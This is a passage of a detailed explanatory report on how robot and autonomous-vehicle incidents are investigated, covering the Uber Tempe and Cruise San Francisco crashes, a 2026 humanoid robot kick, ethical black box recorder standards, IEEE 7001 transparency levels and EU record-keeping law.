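If the muscle sensors had worked, they could have shown whether Paul tensed his arms and whether the suit amplified the effort. This might have distinguished a push from a stumble in which Mike dragged Paul's arm along. But the sensors would not have shown why Paul tensed his arms, because a man can use the same muscles to shove a colleague as to brace himself against being knocked over.

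Even the evidence about movement had gaps, so the log could show no push when there had been one. The suit's motors drove only the elbows, so Paul could have shoved Mike with his shoulders or body weight while his elbows stayed still. The recorder also took only one reading a second, and a quick shove could begin and end between readings.

The formal tests of intent need a program whose goals investigators can read or whose decision they can rerun, so they can't be used on Paul. To show that he acted on purpose, investigators would need evidence about him, such as a threat a witness overheard. The log would be more useful for disproving part of an accusation. If it had reliably shown that the suit was off during the scuffle, Mike could still have been pushed, but not with the suit's added strength.

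### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

Self-driving cars record far more than the exoskeleton did. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigated the crash, published a timeline from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
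|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between "still" and "travelling in the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would travel in the next lane |
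| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

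The table shows that the software kept changing the label, but investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software to see why the changes mattered. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

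The one-second pause was also part of the design. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The data confirm the pause, but the reason for it comes from Uber. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. A faithful answer to "Why didn't you brake?" would have to include these rules as well as the labels.

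Uber relied on the operator to step in. A camera inside the car showed that she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An explanation that ended with her behaviour could leave out other causes. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they did not entirely control.

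The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but it also found weaknesses in other safeguards. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely checked what the remaining one was doing, and disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control. The NTSB attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision to an inadequate safety culture.

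Two companies also offered counterfactuals. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. Both results are hypothetical, and both companies had an interest in them. The NTSB checked the car's recorded motion against Volvo's separate recording modules and found the two consistent. It could not check the labels in a similar way because Volvo's detection system was off.

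### San Francisco, 2023: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

The main source is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent supplied a technical analysis. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in these documents and criticised the car's design independently. The car's data show this sequence, counted from the moment it hit her:

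- **0.3 seconds before:** The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian for the last time.
- **0 seconds:** The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph, but the software registered a collision on the car's side.
- **1.78 seconds:** The car came to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds:** It began to move again in order to pull over.
- **5.8 seconds:** After a wheel had slipped against her body, the software detected a mismatch between the wheels and began to stop the car.
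- **8.8 seconds:** The car came to rest. It had dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced the second movement to the software mistaking a frontal collision for a side collision. Just before the impact, the laser scanners used for locating collisions detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but for a side collision it had the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting that position as a place to stop.

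A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but didn't classify or track them. The video therefore contained information that the software didn't use in its decision, and someone who watched only the video might wrongly assume that the car had recognized her and driven on anyway.

Unlike in the exoskeleton case, the data help with the question of intent. The software's model did not include a person under the car, so the software could not have chosen the movement in order to drag her. But the data do not rule out carelessness by the designers. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman replies that a car can be unsafe without one if its design can't cope with the situation. In his view, when a pedestrian who had probably just been hit disappeared, the car should have stayed still until a remote operator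 approved further movement. The remote staff connected when the car was already pulling over.

Even with detailed data, the experts also disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact by braking earlier. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the other driver's collision. Koopman, citing calculations in the same analysis, says that braking when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact.

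### What Cruise said about it

The company's internal messages form a second record, which shows what its staff knew when they spoke to reporters:

| Time | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 12:16 a.m. | Communications staff, unaware of the second movement, drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely straight after the impact |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath |
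| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the public account |
| Afternoon | Staff were still giving reporters the original statement and showing them a video that ended at the impact |
| 13 October | The company removed the statement from its prepared answers |

The car did stop, for about a twentieth of a second. The statement was an honest mistake when staff drafted it, but by morning the company knew it was misleading. One person told Quinn Emanuel that leaders feared losing credibility if they edited it after publication.

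Cruise's staff planned to show regulators the full video and wait for questions. They did not bring up the dragging in their first meetings, and connection problems probably interfered with the video in three meetings that day. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety agency also omitted the dragging, although the agency required a description of events after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It had collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The firm was working for the companies under investigation, so its conclusion deserves some caution. Still, only the messages and interviews it gathered could show why the public account left out the second movement.

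### A kick without a published log

Much less is known about an incident on 1 June 2026, when a Unitree G1 humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, turned and kicked a boy in the stomach. His parents said afterwards he was all right.

*中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), cites Chinese media as saying that the park's manager was controlling the robot that kicked a boy. Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* cautions that no official had confirmed remote control. According to 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), when reporters tried to find out more, the park hung up on them and a city office told them the person in charge was busy.

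The most useful later report, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), describes the kick alongside several similar accidents. It reports that children were watching at close range with no barrier in front of them. None of these reports cites a log from the robot or an official finding about the cause.

Confirming that somebody held a remote control would not be enough to explain the kick. The operator might have commanded that particular kick, or started a stored routine that included it. The robot had been moving forward as it performed, so a routine that was safe where it started could have become dangerous a few steps later. After the kick, the robot stopped and stepped back, which could have been the operator's doing or part of the program. An investigator would need to know when the operator sent commands, which routine was running, where the robot was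 and whether it detected the boy. Without those records, the video could show a deliberate kick, a careless one or a fault.

Other people still offered explanations. The park posted a video of the robot wearing a sign that admitted fault and blamed its master, a legendary martial artist. A commenter quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* wrote that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing". Both the park's joke and the comment treat the robot as the culprit, and neither helps establish whether the operator could see the boy.

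In an earlier case, the institution did give a cause. A robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face in November 2025, and she lost four teeth. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. That may be true, but it leaves out other gaps in safety. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the operator was still in training and that there was no solid barrier. It also reports that the family had asked for training records and had not received any.

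### What accident statistics leave out

Even counting injuries from robots is hard. Winfield and colleagues searched the accident records of the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, for the word "robot" and found 43 cases since 1984, of which 29 were fatal. NIOSH, a US research institute, counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many in a shorter period. Evidently, the keyword search misses many cases or the two organizations count differently.

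The causes given in workplace studies often concern the worker. Winfield and colleagues summarise a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006. In most of them, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. Only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while people were dealing with a fault. The study also mentions inattention and forgetfulness. These findings are useful for training and for building barriers, but a movement the worker did not expect may have been normal for the robot. To explain the movement, an investigator would need to know which step of its program the robot was executing and what its sensors, if it had any, detected.

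Reports about surgical robots focus more on the machine. Winfield and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collected between 2000 and 2013, a period with more than 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The totals don't show how many of the injuries resulted from a malfunction, or what the robot or the surgeon was doing at the time.

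Both kinds of record could miss the lifting robot's role. A workplace report might record that a nurse stepped too close and a patient slipped. A search for malfunctions might find nothing, because the lift stopped as its designers intended. Investigators also found no hardware failure when the cars in Tempe and San Francisco injured people. A useful incident record would therefore include the constraint or rule that produced the movement, even when nothing broke.

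### Asking questions of a log

An investigator with a long log has to find the few entries that matter. Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, propose a system that would let investigators ask about the log in ordinary language. It would store the robot's general knowledge and its recorded experiences as a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. To answer a question, it would work in three steps:

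1. It matches the things mentioned in the question to entries in the graph and extracts the relevant part.
2. A neural network designed for graphs processes that part.
3. A language model uses the result to write an answer.

The system would also store the conversation, so that an investigator could ask a follow-up question without repeating the date and place.

In their imagined example, a robot arm has injured somebody. The investigator asks about a particular hour and learns that the robot was working alone on an assembly task. The investigator then asks whether the robot saw anyone, and learns that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29. Another question reveals that there were unusual forces on the arm at 10:34. The robot was doing the task alone, as it first reported, but an investigator who stopped at that answer could have concluded that nobody was nearby.

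Kunze and colleagues report no experiment, so their proposal doesn't show how often the answers would be right. They list faithfulness as an unsolved problem. Investigators can use the graph to see which entries the system retrieved, but the language model could still draw a wrong conclusion from them. The tool soid, which proves its answers from a program's code, avoids this risk but can't search a day's log for the moment when somebody walked in.

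A staged accident would be a good test for such a system because the organisers know some of the answers. They could ask it when the exoskeleton lost power and compare its answer with the time they disconnected the supply. They should also ask whether Paul pushed Mike on purpose. The correct answer would be that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell.

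## What has to be designed in from the start?

After the staged warehouse accident, the investigators could interview Paul and Mike again, but they could not recover the muscle data that the suit's recorder had failed to capture. Likewise, if a robot's software doesn't store the reasons for a movement at the time, an investigator can only infer them later. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* therefore argues that engineers should design explainability into a robot from the beginning, as they do with safety. For the lifting robot, they would have to settle several things before the first patient gets into the sling.

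### Start with the questions

Engineers need to know what people will ask before they can decide what to record. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people who watched videos or read short accounts of the robots at work. Only 9.8% were why-questions, while 21.4% were about details of the task, such as whether the robot had switched off the washing machine. People rated questions about possible problems as the most important, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something. Why-questions had the second-lowest average importance of the 12 categories.

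A bruised patient may care more about "why" than somebody watching a video of a robot folding shirts, so a manufacturer should put the question to the people who will use the lift. The researchers behind the abstract architecture had earlier done something similar for nuclear sites, by describing scenarios to 16 people with a stake in the robots and asking what they would want to know. For the lift, the results might look like this:

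| Who asks | Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Could this happen again? | A list of whom the constraints protect and whom they don't |
| Nurse walking past | What will it do if I come closer? | A way to run the robot's rules on an imagined situation |
| Operator | What can I do now? | The active constraint and the movements it still allows |
| Technician | Which part caused this? | Raw readings, settings and software version |
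| Investigator | What happened first? | Times that match other clocks in the building |

A recorder alone can't answer the first two questions. Answering the patient's question also takes design documents, and answering the nurse's takes a program that can run the rules without moving the arm.

### Choose an architecture with readable reasons

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes sending all of a robot's information through one "Central Executive", made up of a cognitive agent that makes the high-level decisions and an explainer that stores the information the agent used. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects. Other parts of the robot may exchange data directly, to avoid bottlenecks, as long as the Central Executive receives a copy at the same time.

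The explainer can also have the agent evaluate an instruction without carrying it out. In the proposal's example, a nuclear inspector asks a rover why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent tries to select a plan for going there and fails, and the explainer reports that the waypoint is too close to a drum of radioactive waste.

Such a dry run could have prevented the bruise. Before the lift entered a hospital, a tester could have asked it to lower a patient with somebody 0.4 m away and found that the planner had no such option. But the proposed design had not yet been built, and dry runs are also risky if they use the same program that controls the arm. It would be safer to run them on a copy of the program, or only when the sling is empty.

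A robot that learns from demonstrations has no handwritten plans to read. One solution is to put words between seeing and moving, as in SRT-H, the surgical robot that completed its part of a gallbladder operation on eight pig organs. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, describe two neural networks, one for planning and one for movement. The newsletter article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the details:

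1. Every 3 seconds, the planning network processes the five latest images from the endoscope, a camera on a tube.
2. It outputs the next step, such as placing a second clip on the left tube. It also outputs a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag for whether the correction is necessary.
3. The movement network receives either the step or the correction, depending on the flag. It combines this instruction with camera images to produce about 2 seconds of movement.

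In a video on the team's own page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier moves toward both tubes by mistake, and a correction from the planning network makes it clip only one. An investigator with a log of the instructions and flags could find when the robot changed its action. A surgeon could also correct the robot in words.

An instruction such as "Move the right arm to the right" gives no reason for the movement, so nobody can tell from the log which part of the image led to it. Because the movement network also receives images, a developer has to test how closely the robot's movements follow the words, as with any robot that writes before it moves.

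The logged instructions can also be wrong. The planning network predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the flag with 95%, but it predicted the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. The robot still finished every operation, perhaps because more than one correction would have worked or because a later correction made up for a bad one. A successful operation therefore doesn't prove that the logged instructions were right.

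If the lifting robot worked like SRT-H, its log would contain the word "stop" but not the fact that a nurse was close. Engineers could train the planning network to add "because a person is close", but that might not be the real reason. A better design would use a neural network to locate people and an ordinary rule to stop the robot when someone is closer than 0.5 m. The reason for the stop would then be readable. It would still be unclear why the network sometimes mistakes a curtain for a nurse, but that is a smaller gap in the explanation.

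### Decide what to record

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry an ethical black box, like the one in the exoskeleton. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) added that it should store the internal state of the part that checks the robot's actions against ethical rules. The paper left to later research what else to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect people's privacy.

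A partial answer came in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022). It contains a draft standard for robots that interact with people, with three types of record:

- The **meta data** record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person with contact details. There is only one.
- The **data data** record works like a table of contents. It gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. There is only one of these as well.
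- **Robot data** records fill the rest of the memory. They can hold sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, images, sound, users' commands and the robot's decisions.

When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records first, so it always holds the most recent stretch of the robot's activity.

One field in the robot data record holds a four-character code for the robot's decision, followed by the reason in words. This field would be the most useful for an explanation, but it is optional, and a manufacturer who uses it may still leave the reason blank. Nearly all the robot data fields are optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft by storing only the time, the size of the record and a checksum. A stricter version could require a reason whenever a safety controller overrides a planned movement.

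In the draft's format, a record of the lifting robot's stop might look like this (the contents are invented):

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | Robot data record |
| recS | 014:00000nnn | 14 fields; the recorder fills in the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2026:11:12 | Date |
| ebbT | 10:42:07:350 | Time on the recorder's clock |
| botT | 10:42:05:150 | Time on the robot's clock |
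| actD | 003:+0000.00 | Speed ordered for the lifting motor, in cm/s |
| actV | 003:+0008.00 | Actual speed of the lifting motor, in cm/s |
| decC | 0003:person closer than minimum | Decision (full stop) and reason |
| sysX | 01:front scanner 0.40 m | Reading that triggered the stop |
| sysX | 02:limit 0.50 m, no other active | Active constraint |
| sysX | 03:load 62 kg | Weight in the sling |
| sysX | 04:planner proposed continue only | No option to lower the patient |
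| sysX | 05:software 4.2.1, settings 17 | Versions in force |
| sysX | 06:no data on straps or posture | What the robot did not measure |
| chkS | 7B21E09D | Checksum |

The label sysX marks a field that the manufacturer can define. The lift needs six of these fields because the draft has no standard ones for a laser scanner, a load, an active constraint or a rejected option. Another manufacturer could number or word them differently, and an investigator would then need a separate guide for each make of robot, which would defeat part of the purpose of having a standard.

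### Link each record to a clock and a version

The draft requires two times in each robot data record because the robot's clock may disagree with the recorder's. In the sample record, the robot's clock is 2.2 seconds slow. Suppose the hospital's security camera, whose clock agrees with the recorder's, shows the nurse stepping towards the arm at 10:42:07. The lift stopped about a third of a second later by the recorder's clock, but an investigator who had only the robot's time would think it stopped nearly two seconds before she moved, and might start looking for a fault.

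Timestamps can be confusing even in the draft's own example log, where a user's "Run" command has a timestamp almost 11 seconds earlier than the previous record's. This is probably a typing error, but in a real log it could also mean that a clock had jumped or that the command had arrived late.

The draft has an optional field for the robot's version number, but only in the meta data record, and the example uses it for the robot's model rather than its software. If a manufacturer used the field for the software version and updated the lift's software on Tuesday, Monday's records would be listed under Tuesday's version number. A technician who replayed Monday's stop on the new software might see the robot carry on lifting and conclude that the record was wrong. The sample record therefore includes its own software and settings versions.

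### How often to sample

The lift's arm stopped in 0.2 seconds. While it brakes, a load sensor would register a short spike in force, which the technician needs to see to judge how hard the stop was. If the recorder takes one reading a second, and the spike can begin at any moment between readings, the chance of catching it is 0.2 / 1, or one in five. The draft suggests a default of one reading every 2 seconds for motors and short-range sensors, which lowers the chance to one in ten.

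At 1,000 readings a second, the recorder would catch about 200 readings of the same spike, but it would need far more memory. For 40 channels of 4 bytes each:

40 × 4 bytes × 1,000 per second = 160,000 bytes per second

160,000 × 3,600 seconds = 576 MB per hour

This figure excludes video. The draft's text format would multiply it, since a labelled motor value takes at least 16 characters instead of 4 bytes. The draft's example also includes images of 307,200 bytes each. Recording one every 10 seconds would add about 110 MB an hour, or twice that in the hexadecimal text the draft prescribes.

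Two compromises avoid most of this. The recorder could write one entry a second but include the highest and lowest value each sensor measured during that second. This would preserve the height of the spike but lose its shape and exact timing. Or the recorder could keep the last 30 seconds at full speed in temporary memory and save them, along with the following 30 seconds, whenever the safety controller steps in. Each stop would then take up only 9.6 MB.

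If the robot saves data only around a stop, it will miss events that the software doesn't detect. If the patient slipped during a smooth lift, nothing would trigger the recording. Staff could press a button to save the data, but a nurse will look after the patient first, so the temporary memory should cover more than 30 seconds. Ten minutes of data recorded at full speed would take 96 MB.

### Protect the record

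A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a record. If a memory fault changes a digit, recalculating the checksum will almost certainly give a different code. But the draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, which doesn't protect against fraud, because anyone who alters the record can calculate a matching code. A digital signature would be harder to forge, provided that neither the hospital nor the manufacturer could use the signing key alone. If each signature also covered the previous record, a deleted entry would leave a visible break. The draft also needs a small correction, because it specifies a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits.

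Overwriting can destroy evidence without any bad intent. If the memory holds two days of records and the patient's family complains on the third day, the record of the stop has already been overwritten. The draft doesn't provide a way to lock the records of an incident, so a manufacturer would have to add one.

The draft also requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder can't disturb the robot's movements. Yet the draft lists helping a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" as one of the recorder's benefits, and RoboTIPS, the British research project behind it, planned to use the recorder for explanations. Winfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that a robot breaks the one-way rule if it reads its own recorder to explain itself, but they don't offer a solution.

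Two remedies seem workable. The robot could send the same data to a second store, as in the Central Executive, and the explainer could read only that copy. After an incident, an investigator would compare the two stores, since a difference could reveal a fault or tampering. Alternatively, a separate device, such as a tablet at the nurses' station, could read the recorder and display the explanation with no connection back to the robot's controls. The tablet is simpler, but the robot couldn't then speak to a patient in the sling.

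Later versions of the standard could have dealt with such problems. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called draft 0.1 incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. The University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports that the researchers also presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a parliamentary group's meeting. But the project's list of *Publications and useful links*, which runs to February 2025, includes no later draft, so manufacturers who want to follow the standard still have to fill its gaps themselves.

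### Levels of transparency

How much should a robot be able to explain? IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that it covers care robots. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarised the draft's levels for robots:

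| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, or a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
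| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualising the log |

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes level 5 for users as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

Because the investigators' levels are cumulative, a robot could log every decision with its reason and still stay at level 2 if its log isn't in the standard format that level 3 requires. In 2021, no such format existed for robots in general, and the ethical black box draft was an attempt to supply one. But a robot could follow that draft and reach level 3 with the reasons left blank, because they become compulsory only at level 4.

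The levels for users are not cumulative, so a manufacturer can provide a simulation without a manual. A robot counts as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A hospital that reads "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure should ask which level the robot reached and for which group.

The standard bases the choice of level on a risk assessment. In one of the paper's invented examples, a company designs a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It decides that levels 1 and 2 are enough for users, because lights and sounds can show what the machine is doing, and that level 3 is enough for investigators, because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The lifting robot also has few behaviours, but one of them can make a patient slip, so it needs the "why" and "what if" functions and a log that includes reasons. It should also have a visualisation tool, which the investigators of the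 exoskeleton accident wished they had.

The service technician has no levels of her own in the standard. Those for investigators come closest to what she needs.

Another gap is that a user has to ask for an explanation. A patient may not know that a stop could have hurt her, or that the robot can answer questions. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a different scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 1, people can get an explanation while the system is running. At level 2, the system detects behaviour that needs explaining and offers an explanation unprompted. At level 5, the system can explain all its behaviour, past, future and hypothetical, to every relevant group. For the lift, level 2 could be a simple rule that every sudden stop triggers a message to the operator.

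### Test the explanations before release

A system meets an IEEE 7001 level if it has the required function. The standard's definition of transparency includes honesty, which rules out false or deceptive information, but somebody has to check that the "why" function meets this requirement. In their scoresheet, Winikoff and colleagues ask how reliably the explanations match the system's reasoning and what the developers have done to ensure this.

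They consider explanations more reliable when a program draws them directly from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what the system did and which factors it used. If a developer uses a separate, simpler model to produce explanations, the explanations can stop matching how the system makes decisions, so the developer has to run faithfulness tests like the one with the mannequins and the bed rail.

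Before releasing the lift, the manufacturer could stage 60 stops with known causes, such as a person, a curtain, a misadjusted scanner and a brake fault. If all 60 explanations are correct, the true error rate for stops of this kind is probably below 5%. (At a 5% error rate, the chance of 60 correct explanations in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.) Causes that nobody thought to stage could still produce false explanations. The tester should also unplug sensors and the recorder to check whether the log distinguishes "zero" from "no data".

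The results belong in the robot's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a particular use. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) includes two kinds of transparency in this argument: machine transparency, which concerns the system and its data, and assurance transparency, which concerns the decisions people made while building the system. If a fleet of robotic taxis keeps failing to give way in certain places, investigators may need to know what was in the training data, who changed it and why.

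For the lift, the decision trace can show that the limit was 0.5 m. Only the safety case could show why the engineers chose 0.5 m and a dead stop, and whether anyone considered the person in the sling. The safety case could also include a claim about explanations, such as "after every stop, the record identifies the constraint that caused it", with the 60 staged stops as evidence.

Templates for such arguments exist. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites one for the interpretability of machine learning in safety-critical systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends the approach to cars controlled by vision-language-action models. Engineers can use a template as a reminder to supply evidence, but using one doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

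### Cost, privacy, performance and secrecy

Manufacturers may object to the cost, most of which comes from giving the recorder access to the robot's internal decisions, testing the explanations and training people to use them. Storage is a small part of it. At 576 MB an hour, a one-terabyte drive holds about 1,700 hours before the recorder has to overwrite anything. Some of the other work pays for itself, because engineers can use the same records to find faults and improve the robot. A hospital also needs less detail from a vacuum cleaner than from a machine that lifts people.

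Privacy is a more serious objection. The black box draft allows for images, sound and users' spoken commands, and a camera on the lift would film patients in hospital gowns. The imagined vacuum cleaner avoids the problem by storing no personal data. The lift can't do this so easily, because a distance reading doesn't show, as a picture would, whether the scanner detected a nurse or a curtain. Even without pictures, anyone with the ward's schedule could identify the patient from a weight of 62 kg and a time.

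A reasonable compromise would be to store depth images, which show shapes but not faces, from the few seconds around each stop. The manufacturer could encrypt them, and the recorder could delete them after a fixed period unless somebody reports an incident. The log also shows which nurses keep walking too close to the robot, and if managers use it to discipline them, nurses may stop reporting near misses. The hospital should decide before installation who may read the records and for what purpose, within legal requirements.

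Some engineers fear that readable steps will make robots perform worse. The evidence from surgery is encouraging but indirect. SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. This is weak evidence of how using words affects performance, because the robot was compared with a surgeon and not with a version of itself that worked without words. Kim and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, and report that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from mistakes. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a platform that splits long tasks into steps and succeeds more than half the time where single-block policies fail.

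But splitting a task can help even if the parts exchange only unreadable numbers, so these results don't rule out that readability itself makes a robot perform worse. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* doesn't rule it out either. It describes a robot that guides the camera during live operations and selects its actions by transparent logic. The robot gave surgeons better views and a lower workload than human assistants did, but the researchers didn't compare it with a less readable robot. For the lift, a hospital might accept a slightly slower robot if it can check the robot's reasons.

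A company may want to keep its methods secret, or worry that attackers will learn from its explanations. The IEEE 7001 paper acknowledges that transparency can conflict with security. But a patient can learn that no rule protects her without seeing the source code, and anyone who watches the lift for a morning can work out roughly how close is too close. The manufacturer can give investigators fuller access under a duty of confidentiality, but it shouldn't decide alone, after an injury, whether to release the log. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that makers of driverless cars often shared their crash data voluntarily, and that the cars' simple recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why.

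### What a manufacturer can still add later

A hospital can add a recorder to a lifting robot it already owns. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes a general-purpose recorder for existing robots. An engineer lists the robot's motors, sensors and decision codes, then writes a function to fetch their values over a network or from inside the controller. The rest of the recorder's program can stay the same for every robot. The manufacturer can also add a better manual, a simulation, a tool for reading the log, synchronised clocks and a button for staff to save a recording.

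The reasons for decisions are harder to add later. The IEEE 7001 paper points out that they lie inside the control software, which a manufacturer's interface for outside programmers doesn't normally expose. An external recorder could store the scanner reading and the stop, and a technician could infer a connection, but she would have to guess the rule unless the manufacturer gave her access to the software.

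Adding a recorder does not give a robot a strap sensor or a plan that its engineers did not include. A recorder with access to the planner could be used to prove that the robot never evaluated lowering the patient as an option. The engineers would still have to change the planner and test the lift again to add that option.

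## What must robots record and explain by law?

IEEE 7001 and the ethical black box draft are voluntary, so a manufacturer can sell a lifting robot that follows neither. The law leaves less choice about some records. In the European Union, however, most of the new rules had not yet begun to apply to robots in early December 2026:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products first sold after 8 December 2026 |
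| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

The last three dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the original dates were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products.

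The lift's manufacturer would have to work with both medical device and machinery rules. EU law treats patient hoists as medical devices, and a hoist with a motor is also a machine. The Medical Device Regulation requires such a device to meet the machinery requirements too, wherever these are more specific than the regulation's own.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains two duties to keep records:

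- **Software log:** The control system must log interventions and any versions of the safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload.
- **Decision record:** If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy, its safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year.

Both records are kept only to show a national authority that the machine meets the safety requirements, and the authority must give reasons for asking. The regulation does not give the hospital, the technician or the patient a right to see them.

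The second duty would probably not apply to the original lift, because "self-evolving" refers mainly to machine learning and the lift compares a distance with a fixed limit. Its manufacturer would have to log a software update but not the stop that bruised the patient. Even for a learned controller, the regulation doesn't list what the decision record must contain. A manufacturer could also argue that a neural network that stopped learning before the sale is no longer evolving.

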